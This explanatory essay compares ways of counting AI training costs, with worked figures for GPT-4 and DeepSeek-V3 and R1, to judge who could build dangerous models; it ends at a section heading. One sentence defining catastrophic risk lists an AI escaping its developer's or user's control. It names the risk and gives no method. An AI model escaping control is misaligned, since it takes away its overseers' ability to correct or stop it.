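# How the way AI training costs are counted changes who seems able to build dangerous models

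## The measures of cost and the questions they answer

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the money a developer spends to produce it, but there is no agreed rule for what to count. An estimate may cover only the electricity, or it may cover the rent on the computer chips, part or all of their purchase price, or all the research that came before. Totals for the same model can range from a few million dollars to more than a billion.

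The difference matters because people use the cost of a model to judge who else could build one. Only some large companies and governments could build a model that costs a billion dollars, but universities, mid-sized firms and many rich individuals could build one that costs five million. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) observe in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that governments increasingly treat spending and computing as stand-ins for what a model can do and how risky it is.

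### How developers train a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them little by little until the network does well on a huge body of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, from which it learns general patterns. This stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In post-training, which takes less computing and more human labour, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding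 good answers.

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Before it, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a company runs experiments at several scales, generates synthetic training data, tests which ideas work, and trains models that it never releases.

After the final training run, the developer still has working chips and the knowledge its staff gained from experiments. Both will also be used for the next model, so anyone estimating the cost of this one has to decide how much of the spending on chips and experiments to include. Most of the disagreement about training costs comes from that decision.

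### What makes a model dangerous

A dangerous model is one that could materially help cause mass casualties or comparable damage. This definition follows recent laws on "frontier" AI, the most capable models of their time. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the same law, lists the conduct covered: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of the developer or user.

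This definition is based on harm, so a model's cost doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. Cost is relevant because models tend to become more capable as developers use more computing and data, which makes a costly model more likely to have abilities that could do great harm. A developer with a reason to look small can weaken this tendency.

### From computing to money

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler add that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, and that it is an open question whether to include post-training. Once somebody has settled on a number of operations, this formula turns it into dollars:

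cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieves, which is less than all of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Multiplying the two gives the chip's actual speed, and multiplying that by 3,600 gives the work it does in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP by this hourly figure gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the last term, the price of a chip-hour, gives the cost.

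Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on all 10,000 chips in its cluster, which takes 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip has the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and runs at 30% utilization, it performs about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour. The whole run then takes about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $43 million.

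A developer knows how many chip-hours it used, but an outsider often has only an estimate of the FLOP and must guess the utilization and the price per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allow for pre-training utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same 2.3 × 10^25 operations cost between $28 million and $130 million. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of post-training, is even less efficient because the model spends much of its time generating answers, so each operation costs more.

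### Five prices for one run

To price the hypothetical run in other ways, suppose each chip costs $40,000 installed, the cluster draws 14 megawatts, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour.

| Measure | What it includes | What it omits | Invented cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | The up-front price of chips, servers and networking | Buildings, power, staff, data | $400 million |
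| Amortized cost | The part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, usually with electricity added | The remaining value of the hardware, staff, data, experiments | $25 million, or $27 million with electricity |
| Rental cost | Chip-hours at a market price, which has to cover the provider's hardware, power, buildings and profit | The developer's staff and data, and experiments outside the run | $43 million |
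| Marginal cost | The extra spending that one more run requires, given what the actor already has | Everything the actor has already paid for | About $2.4 million if the chips would stand idle |
| Full-stack cost | Hardware, buildings, power, staff, data, experiments and failed runs | Work by others that the developer gets free | $173 million to $432 million for computing alone |

Acquisition cost is the least uncertain of the hardware figures. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate it by multiplying the price of a bare chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by about 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Together these roughly double the price, so the $40,000 in the example would fit a chip that sells for about $20,000. The estimate leaves out interest on loans. For models trained on GPUs, they expect it to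 be accurate within a factor of two, compared with a factor of three or four for amortized cost.

Amortized cost is less certain because it depends on an assumption about how fast chips lose value. The straight-line method spreads the price evenly over an assumed lifespan. If that lifespan is four years, 90 days account for about a sixteenth of the $400 million, which gives the $25 million in the table. Cottier and colleagues prefer a curve on which hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. On their curve, the 90 days would take $31 million off the value of a new cluster but only $22 million off that of a year-old one.

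The four-year lifespan is also an assumption. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for chips from the 2020 generation. If the hypothetical cluster lasted nine years, the straight-line charge for the run would fall to $11 million.

Rental prices have moved a lot, although rental cost looks more solid because it comes from a market. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a one-year contract for an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gave a cloud price of $3.28 in September, up 22% in a month. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 and the median advertised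 rate at $3.53. In late November, The Information published *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

These figures mix contracts, completed rentals and advertisements, so they don't form one series. They do show that the $2 in the example is now on the low side, and that the "market price" depends on the month and the index. At the prices just listed, the same invented run on the same chips would cost between $37 million and $76 million.

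Rental and amortized costs can move in opposite directions. An ageing H100 loses value every month on any ordinary depreciation schedule, but its rent rose through the summer of 2026. Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were, on average, about twice as high as amortized ones in the historical data they studied. They consider the rental figures too high for most leading developers, who own their chips or negotiate private rates.

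Full-stack cost has the widest range because it depends on how much research one counts toward a model. If the final training run takes 10% to 25% of research computing, roughly what Denain and Wu found at three companies, the computing bill at rental prices is $173 million to $432 million. Cottier and colleagues put the total compute for developing a model at only 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, which would make the bill $52 million to $173 million.

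Much of the gap probably comes from differences in scope. Cottier and colleagues aim to count the experiments, failed attempts and evaluations behind one particular model. Denain and Wu divide by everything a company spends on research computing, including basic research and models that are never released. This wider count may assign to today's model the cost of work that benefits a later one. Neither count includes staff. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

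Anyone adding up a full-stack cost also has to choose between the purchase price of the chips and the cost of renting them. Adding the $400 million purchase to a rental bill for the same cluster would count the hardware twice.

### Sunk costs and idle chips

Marginal cost depends on the actor more than any other measure does. If the developer already owns the 10,000 chips, employs the staff, and has no other work for the cluster over the next 90 days, the run adds little cost beyond electricity. Fourteen megawatts for 90 days is 30,240 megawatt-hours, which costs $2.4 million.

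The $400 million spent on the cluster is a sunk cost to the extent that the owner can't get it back. Whatever can't be recovered is gone whether or not the run goes ahead, so it gives no reason either way. An owner who paid full price for the cluster faces the same choice today as one who received it as a gift.

None of the $400 million is sunk before the purchase, so all of it counts in the decision to buy. Once the owner has bought the chips, only the part that can't be recovered is sunk. If the chips could be resold for $250 million, the owner forgoes that amount by keeping them.

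Hardware that would otherwise sit idle may still be worth something to someone else. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that an actor gives up. If the owner could rent out the cluster for $2 per chip-hour, using it for 90 days means giving up $43 million in rent. Electricity is not an additional cost, because a tenant's work would have used power too. The true cost of the run to this owner is therefore about $43 million, minus what it would have cost to find and serve the tenants.

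In the tight market of early 2026, such tenants were easy to find. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, heard of companies subletting parts of clusters they had rented. In a glut, the option of renting out a cluster is worth less. It may be worth almost nothing to an owner who cannot let outsiders in, such as a military laboratory with a secret computer, and for that owner $2.4 million could be close to the right answer. The same idle cluster therefore costs between $2.4 million and $43 million to use, depending on the owner's alternatives, and an outsider could not work out the figure from the finished model.

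### Which measure for which actor

Acquisition cost is the closest measure of how much money an entrant, meaning an actor starting from nothing, must raise before it can begin. Cottier and colleagues recommend it for judging barriers to entry and financial risk, and amortized cost for judging the economics of training and running models over a longer period. In the example, the entrant needs $400 million for hardware, as well as a building with 14 megawatts of power and people who know how to use the hardware.

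Renting lowers the barrier, though by less than the $43 million suggests. SemiAnalysis reports that most large specialised cloud companies prefer to rent out their chips for a year or more. Ten thousand chips at $2 an hour each cost $175 million for a year, even if the tenant doesn't need them for all of the other nine months, though an entrant would use some of that time for experiments. Chips may also be unavailable. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 chips of the H100 generation in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate applies to an entrant, not to a company that already has the chips and is developing its next model.

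An incumbent already has hardware and staff, so its decision about one more training run depends on marginal cost, including the opportunity cost of the chips. Over several years, amortized cost is the better guide because the chips will need replacing. The difference between entrants and incumbents matters for cost-based deterrence, the hope that expense, whether natural or imposed, will keep actors from building a model. A steep tax on new chips would directly hinder an entrant but would do much less to deter an incumbent whose cluster is already running. The tax might raise the rent the incumbent could earn from its chips, and so the opportunity cost of using them, but it would not increase the incumbent's cash spending on the run.

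A follower copies what others have shown to work. It is distinguished by how little it needs to explore, whether or not it owns chips. Denain and Wu describe several shortcuts. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, a competitor can study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

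A follower therefore has to pay for the final training run plus the experiments it can't skip. At the example's rental prices, that comes to between $43 million and $432 million. The low figure applies if the follower can copy perfectly and skip every experiment, and the high one if it copies nothing and has to experiment as heavily as the most research-intensive pioneer. If followers can skip experiments, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern but concluded that three companies were too few to tell.

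A regulator needs a measure that developers cannot reduce by changing their accounting. Marginal cost would be a poor test because an owner of idle chips could report $2.4 million for a run that would cost a developer renting chips $43 million, even if the resulting models were identical. Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the technical costs and computing that a developer puts into producing the final system, including data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model used for distillation. They would exempt resources that others have already released openly and work that serves only to reduce risks to society. Their count is narrower than full-stack cost because it excludes human labour, operations and hardware purchases.

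Casper and colleagues also argue for a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, alongside a separate threshold in dollars. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by changing its mix of data, since data written by people is expensive but takes no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A compute threshold also has the advantage that it doesn't change with the price of renting computing power. Both thresholds leave open how to treat basic research that feeds several models. Casper and colleagues accept that some of this will stay ambiguous, and want developers to justify their choices in itemised reports that an auditor can check.

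## GPT-4: $40 million or $800 million

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its cost. The most detailed outside estimates come from Cottier and colleagues at Stanford University and the research institute Epoch AI. They estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the final training run cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run.

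Both figures are for the same chips doing the same work. A newcomer who wanted to repeat the run on its own hardware would have had to raise $800 million. A company that already owned the cluster and kept it busy for years would have counted roughly $40 million as the cost of training GPT-4.

### The data and the three approaches

Cottier and colleagues started from Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models. They kept the 276 that dated from October 2015 to the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these they picked the 41 that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they came out. They also collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, 52 for purchase and 90 for cloud rental.

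They then estimated the models' costs in three ways. Their preferred approach gives the amortized cost of the final training run, including electricity, and a simpler one gives the cost of renting the computing for that run. The broadest approach counts the computing used throughout a model's development and the research staff's pay. They could apply the broadest approach to only four models because it requires a list of the people who worked on each. They want more evidence on how companies develop models before they recommend it as the default.

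### From $800 million to $40 million

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, a chip that sold for $15,000 in 2020. With the study's markups for the rest of the server and the network, the price comes to about $30,600 per chip, so $800 million buys roughly 26,000 chips.

A count of 26,000 A100 chips fits what else is known about the run. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts GPT-4's training time at 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, 26,000 chips provide about 59 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To do that much computation in that time, the chips would have needed to run at about 32% utilization, which is normal.

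The next step is to work out how much value the hardware lost during those 95 days. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. In the data they rely on, computing per dollar had improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip keeps 10^−0.14 of its value after a year, or about 72%. Their method comes down to two lines:

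value at start = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)

amortized hardware cost ≈ value at start × length of run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, and is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value at any given moment. Over a full year the hardware loses 28% of its value instead of 32%, because each month's loss applies to a smaller remaining value. For a three-month run, the difference hardly matters.

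The A100, the chip used to train GPT-4, came out in May 2020. The study allows 90 days for delivery, so the chips start ageing in August 2020. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so a 95-day run began around May. The chips were then about 1.75 years old and worth 57% of their original price, or $455 million. Ninety-five days is 0.26 of a year, and $455 million × 0.26 × 0.32 is $38 million. Electricity adds a few million, bringing the total to about $40 million.

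Of its original $800 million value, the hardware had lost $345 million before the run started and lost another $38 million during it, leaving $417 million at the end. The amortized figure is so low mainly because OpenAI's run was short and used hardware that, on paper, had already lost almost half its value.

The hardware may not have lost that much value. The study counts the chips' age from the A100's release, regardless of when these particular chips were bought. Its price list also shows an A100 selling for $12,500 in 2022, a sixth less than in 2020, while its depreciation curve implies a fall of nearly half over two years. If the price of the whole cluster had also fallen by a sixth, someone buying it just before the run would have paid about $670 million. On the study's curve, that buyer's cluster would have lost $56 million in value during the 95 days, instead of $38 million.

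### How the estimates compare with reported costs

Few developers publish both the computing they used and the money they spent, so Cottier and colleagues found only two models to compare with their estimates. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at a reported $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues had estimated $1.5 million by the rental method and only $0.7 million by the amortized method. An open research collaboration trained the other model, BLOOM, on a public grant. They calculated its actual cost as $1.2 million from the final run's share of the project's energy use, compared with estimates of $2 million for rental and about $0.8 million amortized.

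The amortized method gave a low figure in both cases, which makes it hard to treat $40 million as the price an outsider would have paid to train GPT-4. The two cases don't prove that $40 million is too low, because OPT used about a fiftieth of GPT-4's compute and the $2,500 an hour in Meta's log was a rough figure.

If GPT-4's rental cost was twice its amortized cost, the average ratio in the study, then renting the chips cost around $80 million, or $1.35 per chip-hour. That rate already includes a discount. Cottier and colleagues learned from cloud companies that large customers can negotiate prices well below the public ones, so they used the price for a three-year commitment, even for developers who might have committed for less time.

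### Experiments and staff

The $40 million covers one successful training run. Cottier and colleagues put the total compute used to develop the model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on models from 2020 to 2022. The smaller versions of GPT-3 used 14% as much compute as the main run. OPT's developers put their total at roughly twice the largest run. The BLOOM project spent about 63% of its energy outside the final run, which implies a factor of 2.7. Newer Epoch AI data on spending at three companies imply a factor of four to ten, though with a wider definition of research.

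With experiments included, the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4 rises to $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs in the four models the group studied in detail, so the total development cost of GPT-4 would be about $140 million to $190 million.

Staff account for most of the rest. Their share is 29% to 49%, or 19% to 33% without equity, and the estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. OpenAI credited 284 people on GPT-4, but nobody outside the company knows how much of their time they spent on it. The study assumes that each person spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on the model, with a median of 20%, and that median pay was $330,000 a year. It leaves out operations and data-centre staff and the cost of acquiring training data.

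A developer following OpenAI can skip some of the experiments, so $140 million to $190 million is a rough upper limit on what it would spend. An entrant that has to do its own exploring could easily spend more, because OpenAI already had GPT-3 and the people who had built it.

### How long a chip lasts

Companies usually use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost of hardware evenly over its useful life, so a 95-day run is charged the same amount whether the chips are new or old. The table applies both methods to the $800 million cluster, excluding the cost of electricity.

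| Assumption | Charge for GPT-4's run |
|---|---|
| Value falls by 0.10 orders of magnitude a year | $32 million |
| Value falls by 0.14 (the study's rate) | $38 million |
| Value falls by 0.18 | $42 million |
| Value falls by 0.30 | $43 million |
| Straight line over three years | $69 million |
| Straight line over six years | $35 million |
| Straight line over nine years | $23 million |

On the study's curve, the rate at which chips lose value makes little difference to the estimated cost. If they lose value faster, they lose a larger share of it during the training run, but they are also worth less when the run begins. For chips that are 21 months old, the two effects nearly cancel, and no rate of decline raises the formula's result above about $44 million. Cottier and colleagues saw the same pattern across all their models, where rates between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year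 changed the average cost by at most 15%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the recent improvement in chip performance per dollar at 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, which would give $41 million for GPT-4.

Under straight-line depreciation, nothing offsets a change in the assumed life, so halving it doubles the charge. This is why investors have spent the past year arguing about how long AI chips last. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, estimated in late 2025 that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) explains his reasoning. Microsoft and Alphabet have changed the assumed life of some classes of server to four to six years. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every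 12 to 18 months, and Burry argues that each one shortens the economic life of the last.

The physical evidence suggests that chips last a long time. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud kept its P100 chips until nine years after their launch and Microsoft's kept its V100s for eight, and that failure was not why either company retired them. In one academic cluster, technicians replaced only 0.36% of the A100s a year. Cottier and colleagues left failures out of their formula because they had calculated that the chips used to train BLOOM would have lasted 3.7 years on average even if every failure during training had been fatal. The newer data suggest that they were right to do so.

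Burry can accept all this, since a chip may run perfectly well and still earn very little. The rental market is better evidence against him. Duprey cites Carmen Li, the head of a firm that tracks GPU rents, who says rents for some older chips have risen even as newer generations have arrived. Nvidia also says its chips are fully in use at every cloud company it supplies, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. These reports come from a time of shortage. Duprey points out that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for old chips.

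The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the two sides are partly talking about different things. Historical cost is what the company paid for the chip. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today. Replacement value is what the same computing capability would cost today. Rajgopal adds value in use, which is what the chip will earn in its owner's business and which outsiders can't see.

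These distinctions also apply to GPT-4. The study's curve tracks replacement value, because it falls as new chips deliver more computing per dollar. Straight-line depreciation spreads historical cost evenly over the chips' life. Rents are a clue to exit value, or what the chips would sell for, which can hold up in a shortage even as replacement value keeps falling. A company that finished a three-month run in the summer of 2026, when rents were rising, may have ended it with chips that would have sold for as much as at the start. Measured by exit value, that run would have used up almost nothing except electricity, while on the study's curve the chips would have lost about 8% of their value.

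How long the hardware is assumed to last matters less to who can build a model than whether the developer has to buy the cluster. Assuming a life of nine years instead of three cuts the estimated cost of GPT-4's training run from $69 million to $23 million, a factor of three. Counting the price of the whole cluster, instead of only the share the run used up, raises the cost by a factor of about twenty.

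### What a buyer, a renter and an owner would pay

A buyer in 2022 needed about $800 million at the study's prices, or perhaps $670 million at that year's prices, regardless of how long the chips would last. Chip life still matters to the buyer, because hardware that keeps its value can be collateral for a loan and can be sold afterwards. Lenders would be much more cautious if chips became worthless in three years. So if Burry's opponents are right that old chips keep their value, an entrant may find it somewhat easier to raise the money than the acquisition cost suggests.

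The $800 million also leaves out the building, its power supply and its cooling. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre. Servers account for about $650 million of the $800 million for GPT-4's cluster. If they also made up 60% of its total cost, owning and running the cluster would have cost about $1.1 billion over its life.

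A renter avoids that outlay if someone will rent it 26,000 chips for three months. The $80 million estimate uses a price that cloud companies offer to customers who commit for three years. A renter held to the full three years would owe about $920 million, more than the hardware cost to buy, though it would have time for eleven runs of the same length. OpenAI was better placed than an ordinary renter because Microsoft was both its investor and its cloud provider. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. The amount it paid Microsoft for GPT-4's run is private and may differ from both the $40 million and $80 million estimates.

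An owner with a working cluster would have paid a few million dollars for electricity. It would also have given up rental income of up to $80 million, if it could have found customers at the estimated price. For the owner, the $40 million is the amount one run should contribute to replacing the hardware, assuming other work will use the chips for the rest of their working lives. Someone who buys 26,000 chips, trains one model and then leaves the cluster idle has spent $800 million on that model, minus the chips' resale value.

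Google is unusual among chip owners because it designs its own. It doesn't sell these chips, called TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated Google's cost per chip at about $5,000, the geometric mean of a manufacturing estimate and the price of a comparable GPU. Partly because of this low chip cost, they estimate that the final training run of Gemini Ultra cost Google $30 million, a price no other actor could have gotten. That is less than their figure for GPT-4, although Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used more than twice the compute.

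### The billion-dollar run

The study's best-known finding is that the amortized cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Rental costs and acquisition costs both grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the choice of hardware measure has little effect on the trend. But excluding the models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are the least certain, raises the growth rate to about 3 times a year.

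Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If GPT-4's $40 million grows by a factor of 2.4 a year for the 3.8 years from its release to January 2027, the result is $1.1 billion ($40 million × 2.4^3.8). The ends of their confidence interval for the growth rate give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

The largest estimate in Epoch AI's cost table is $500 million, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI calculated a rental cost of $490 million by multiplying an estimated 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 by a rent of around $2 an hour. It got the same figure for amortized cost by adding depreciation and electricity, though the two methods usually give different results. EconoTimes reported a rate of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in October 2026, which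 would raise the rental cost to $674 million. The chip-hour count is also uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

Grok 4 cost more to train than the trend predicted. If the record had grown 2.4 times a year, it would have been about $300 million in July 2025. The record also rose unevenly in Epoch AI's table, from $40 million for GPT-4 to only $50 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B sixteen months later, and then tenfold within a year.

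No later estimate in Epoch AI's data appears to have passed it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record using the same data, with the latest observation from July 2026, and still puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest published estimate is about half of what Cottier and colleagues projected for the start of 2027, now a few weeks away.

The available estimates don't show that spending has levelled off, because, as Poleg notes, only some models have them. An undisclosed run could already have passed a billion dollars, and a disclosed one may have too. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI considers a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU per hour. The low values give a total of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. The final run of a company's newest model need not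 be its most expensive. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its total spending on research computing kept growing.

Epoch AI also gives conflicting growth rates for training costs. The page with the cost table still gives 2.4 times a year, while *Trends in AI* gives 3.5. The higher rate is close to the recent growth in training compute for frontier language models, 5 times a year, divided by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), found growth of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times, for models from 2009 to 2022. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record training cost grew about 3 times a year. Over four years, the choice between 2.4 and 3.5 makes more than a fourfold difference, so a projected date for reaching any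 given cost is only a rough guide.

### Will only a few organizations be able to keep up?

Cottier and colleagues infer from the growth rate that only a few large companies and government institutions will be able to afford to train frontier models. They see a possible benefit, because a few developers can coordinate on safety more easily than many, but they also worry about weak public oversight of a powerful technology controlled by so few organizations. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, adds that developers will struggle to raise the capital unless investors believe the returns justify it.

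The acquisition figures support the inference better than the amortized ones do. Many companies could spend $40 million, and quite a few could spend $1 billion, but far fewer could buy the hardware. If acquisition costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from GPT-4's $800 million, a frontier cluster would cost about $26 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for a complete one-gigawatt data centre, $38 billion up front, is of the same order of magnitude. For companies already at the frontier, a billion-dollar run is a modest expense. It would take about a tenth of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

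But the inference is about frontier models, which use increasing amounts of compute. It is of little help in judging who can reach a fixed level of compute that was once out of reach. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. Its cost table alone includes models of that size from seven organizations. One is Mistral, a French start-up, which trained Mistral Large with about half of GPT-4's compute at an amortized cost of $10 million. The cost of matching an old model's abilities also falls as training methods improve.

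If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the rising price of training frontier models only delays other actors, and how long depends on what they already own. In December 2025, Lee estimated that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's every month, each using the equivalent of about 31 hours of the site's computing.

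## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: $294,000, $5.6 million or $1.6 billion

OpenAI kept the cost of GPT-4 private, but DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, published cost figures for two of its models. It released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and said training it cost $5.576 million. A month later it released DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and in September 2025 it said that model cost $294,000. Between the two disclosures, outside analysts estimated that DeepSeek had access to $1.6 billion worth of servers.

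Many people treated these figures as rival answers to one question. But they price different things, and all of them could be right.

### The $5.6 million run

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which greatly reduces the computing it needs. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost down by stage.

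| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is DeepSeek's assumption about the rental price of an H800. The company mostly runs its own data centres, so the total is a rental cost for chips it probably didn't rent. The total covers about 57 days of work by the whole cluster. Right after giving it, DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

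Some people doubted that the run could have been so small, so Epoch AI checked it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to average about 23% of their peak speed for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used. That is a low rate, and Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula for training costs to V3 and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's number.

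Both checks still depend on DeepSeek's own count of the tokens used in training. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, pointed out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size but not that count. He accepted the $6 million figure anyway and disputed only what people compared it with.

### What $294,000 paid for

R1 starts from V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training and before post-training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes how DeepSeek turned V3-Base into a reasoning model, mostly by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the costs. DeepSeek first trained a trial model called R1-Zero on 512 H800s for 198 hours,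 or 101,000 chip-hours. Producing example answers for further training took another 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 each, these 147,000 chip-hours cost $294,000.

The $294,000 figure therefore covers only the post-training that turned V3-Base into R1. Adding the cost of the V3 run, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* did, brings the total to about $5.9 million. That total still omits DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

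The January 2025 version of the paper gave no costs. Epoch AI estimated them from the training method at about $1 million, a little over three times the actual cost. Its estimate of the computing was much further off, because it assumed from DeepSeek's earlier work that the model wrote 65,536 answers per training step, while the later version of the paper gives 512. If Epoch AI's other assumptions are kept roughly the same, R1-Zero's training took about a hundredth of the FLOP it estimated.

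The chips worked so inefficiently that the cost didn't shrink nearly as much. On the same assumptions, their utilization was around 1%, and it would have been only about 5% if the answers were four times as long as Epoch AI thought. A FLOP count can therefore be a poor guide to what reinforcement learning costs.

### The $1.6 billion fleet

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave the largest figure in *DeepSeek Debates*, which SemiAnalysis published at the end of January. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, of which about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s and most of the rest were H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and that operating them cost $944 million.

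DeepSeek shared this hardware with High-Flyer, and the two companies used it for trading, research and running finished models as well as for training. V3's training run occupied 4% of the chips for 57 days, which is 0.6% of the chip time that all 50,000 could provide in a year. The $1.6 billion is the cost of acquiring all the two companies' hardware, and V3 accounts for only a small part of it.

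The $1.6 billion figure is much less certain than the $5.6 million, because the number of chips is an outside estimate. Amodei repeated the chip count but warned that nobody could be sure of it, and put the cost of 50,000 such chips at around $1 billion. Patel and colleagues were more confident about the minimum, saying that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

### Buying only the chips that V3 used

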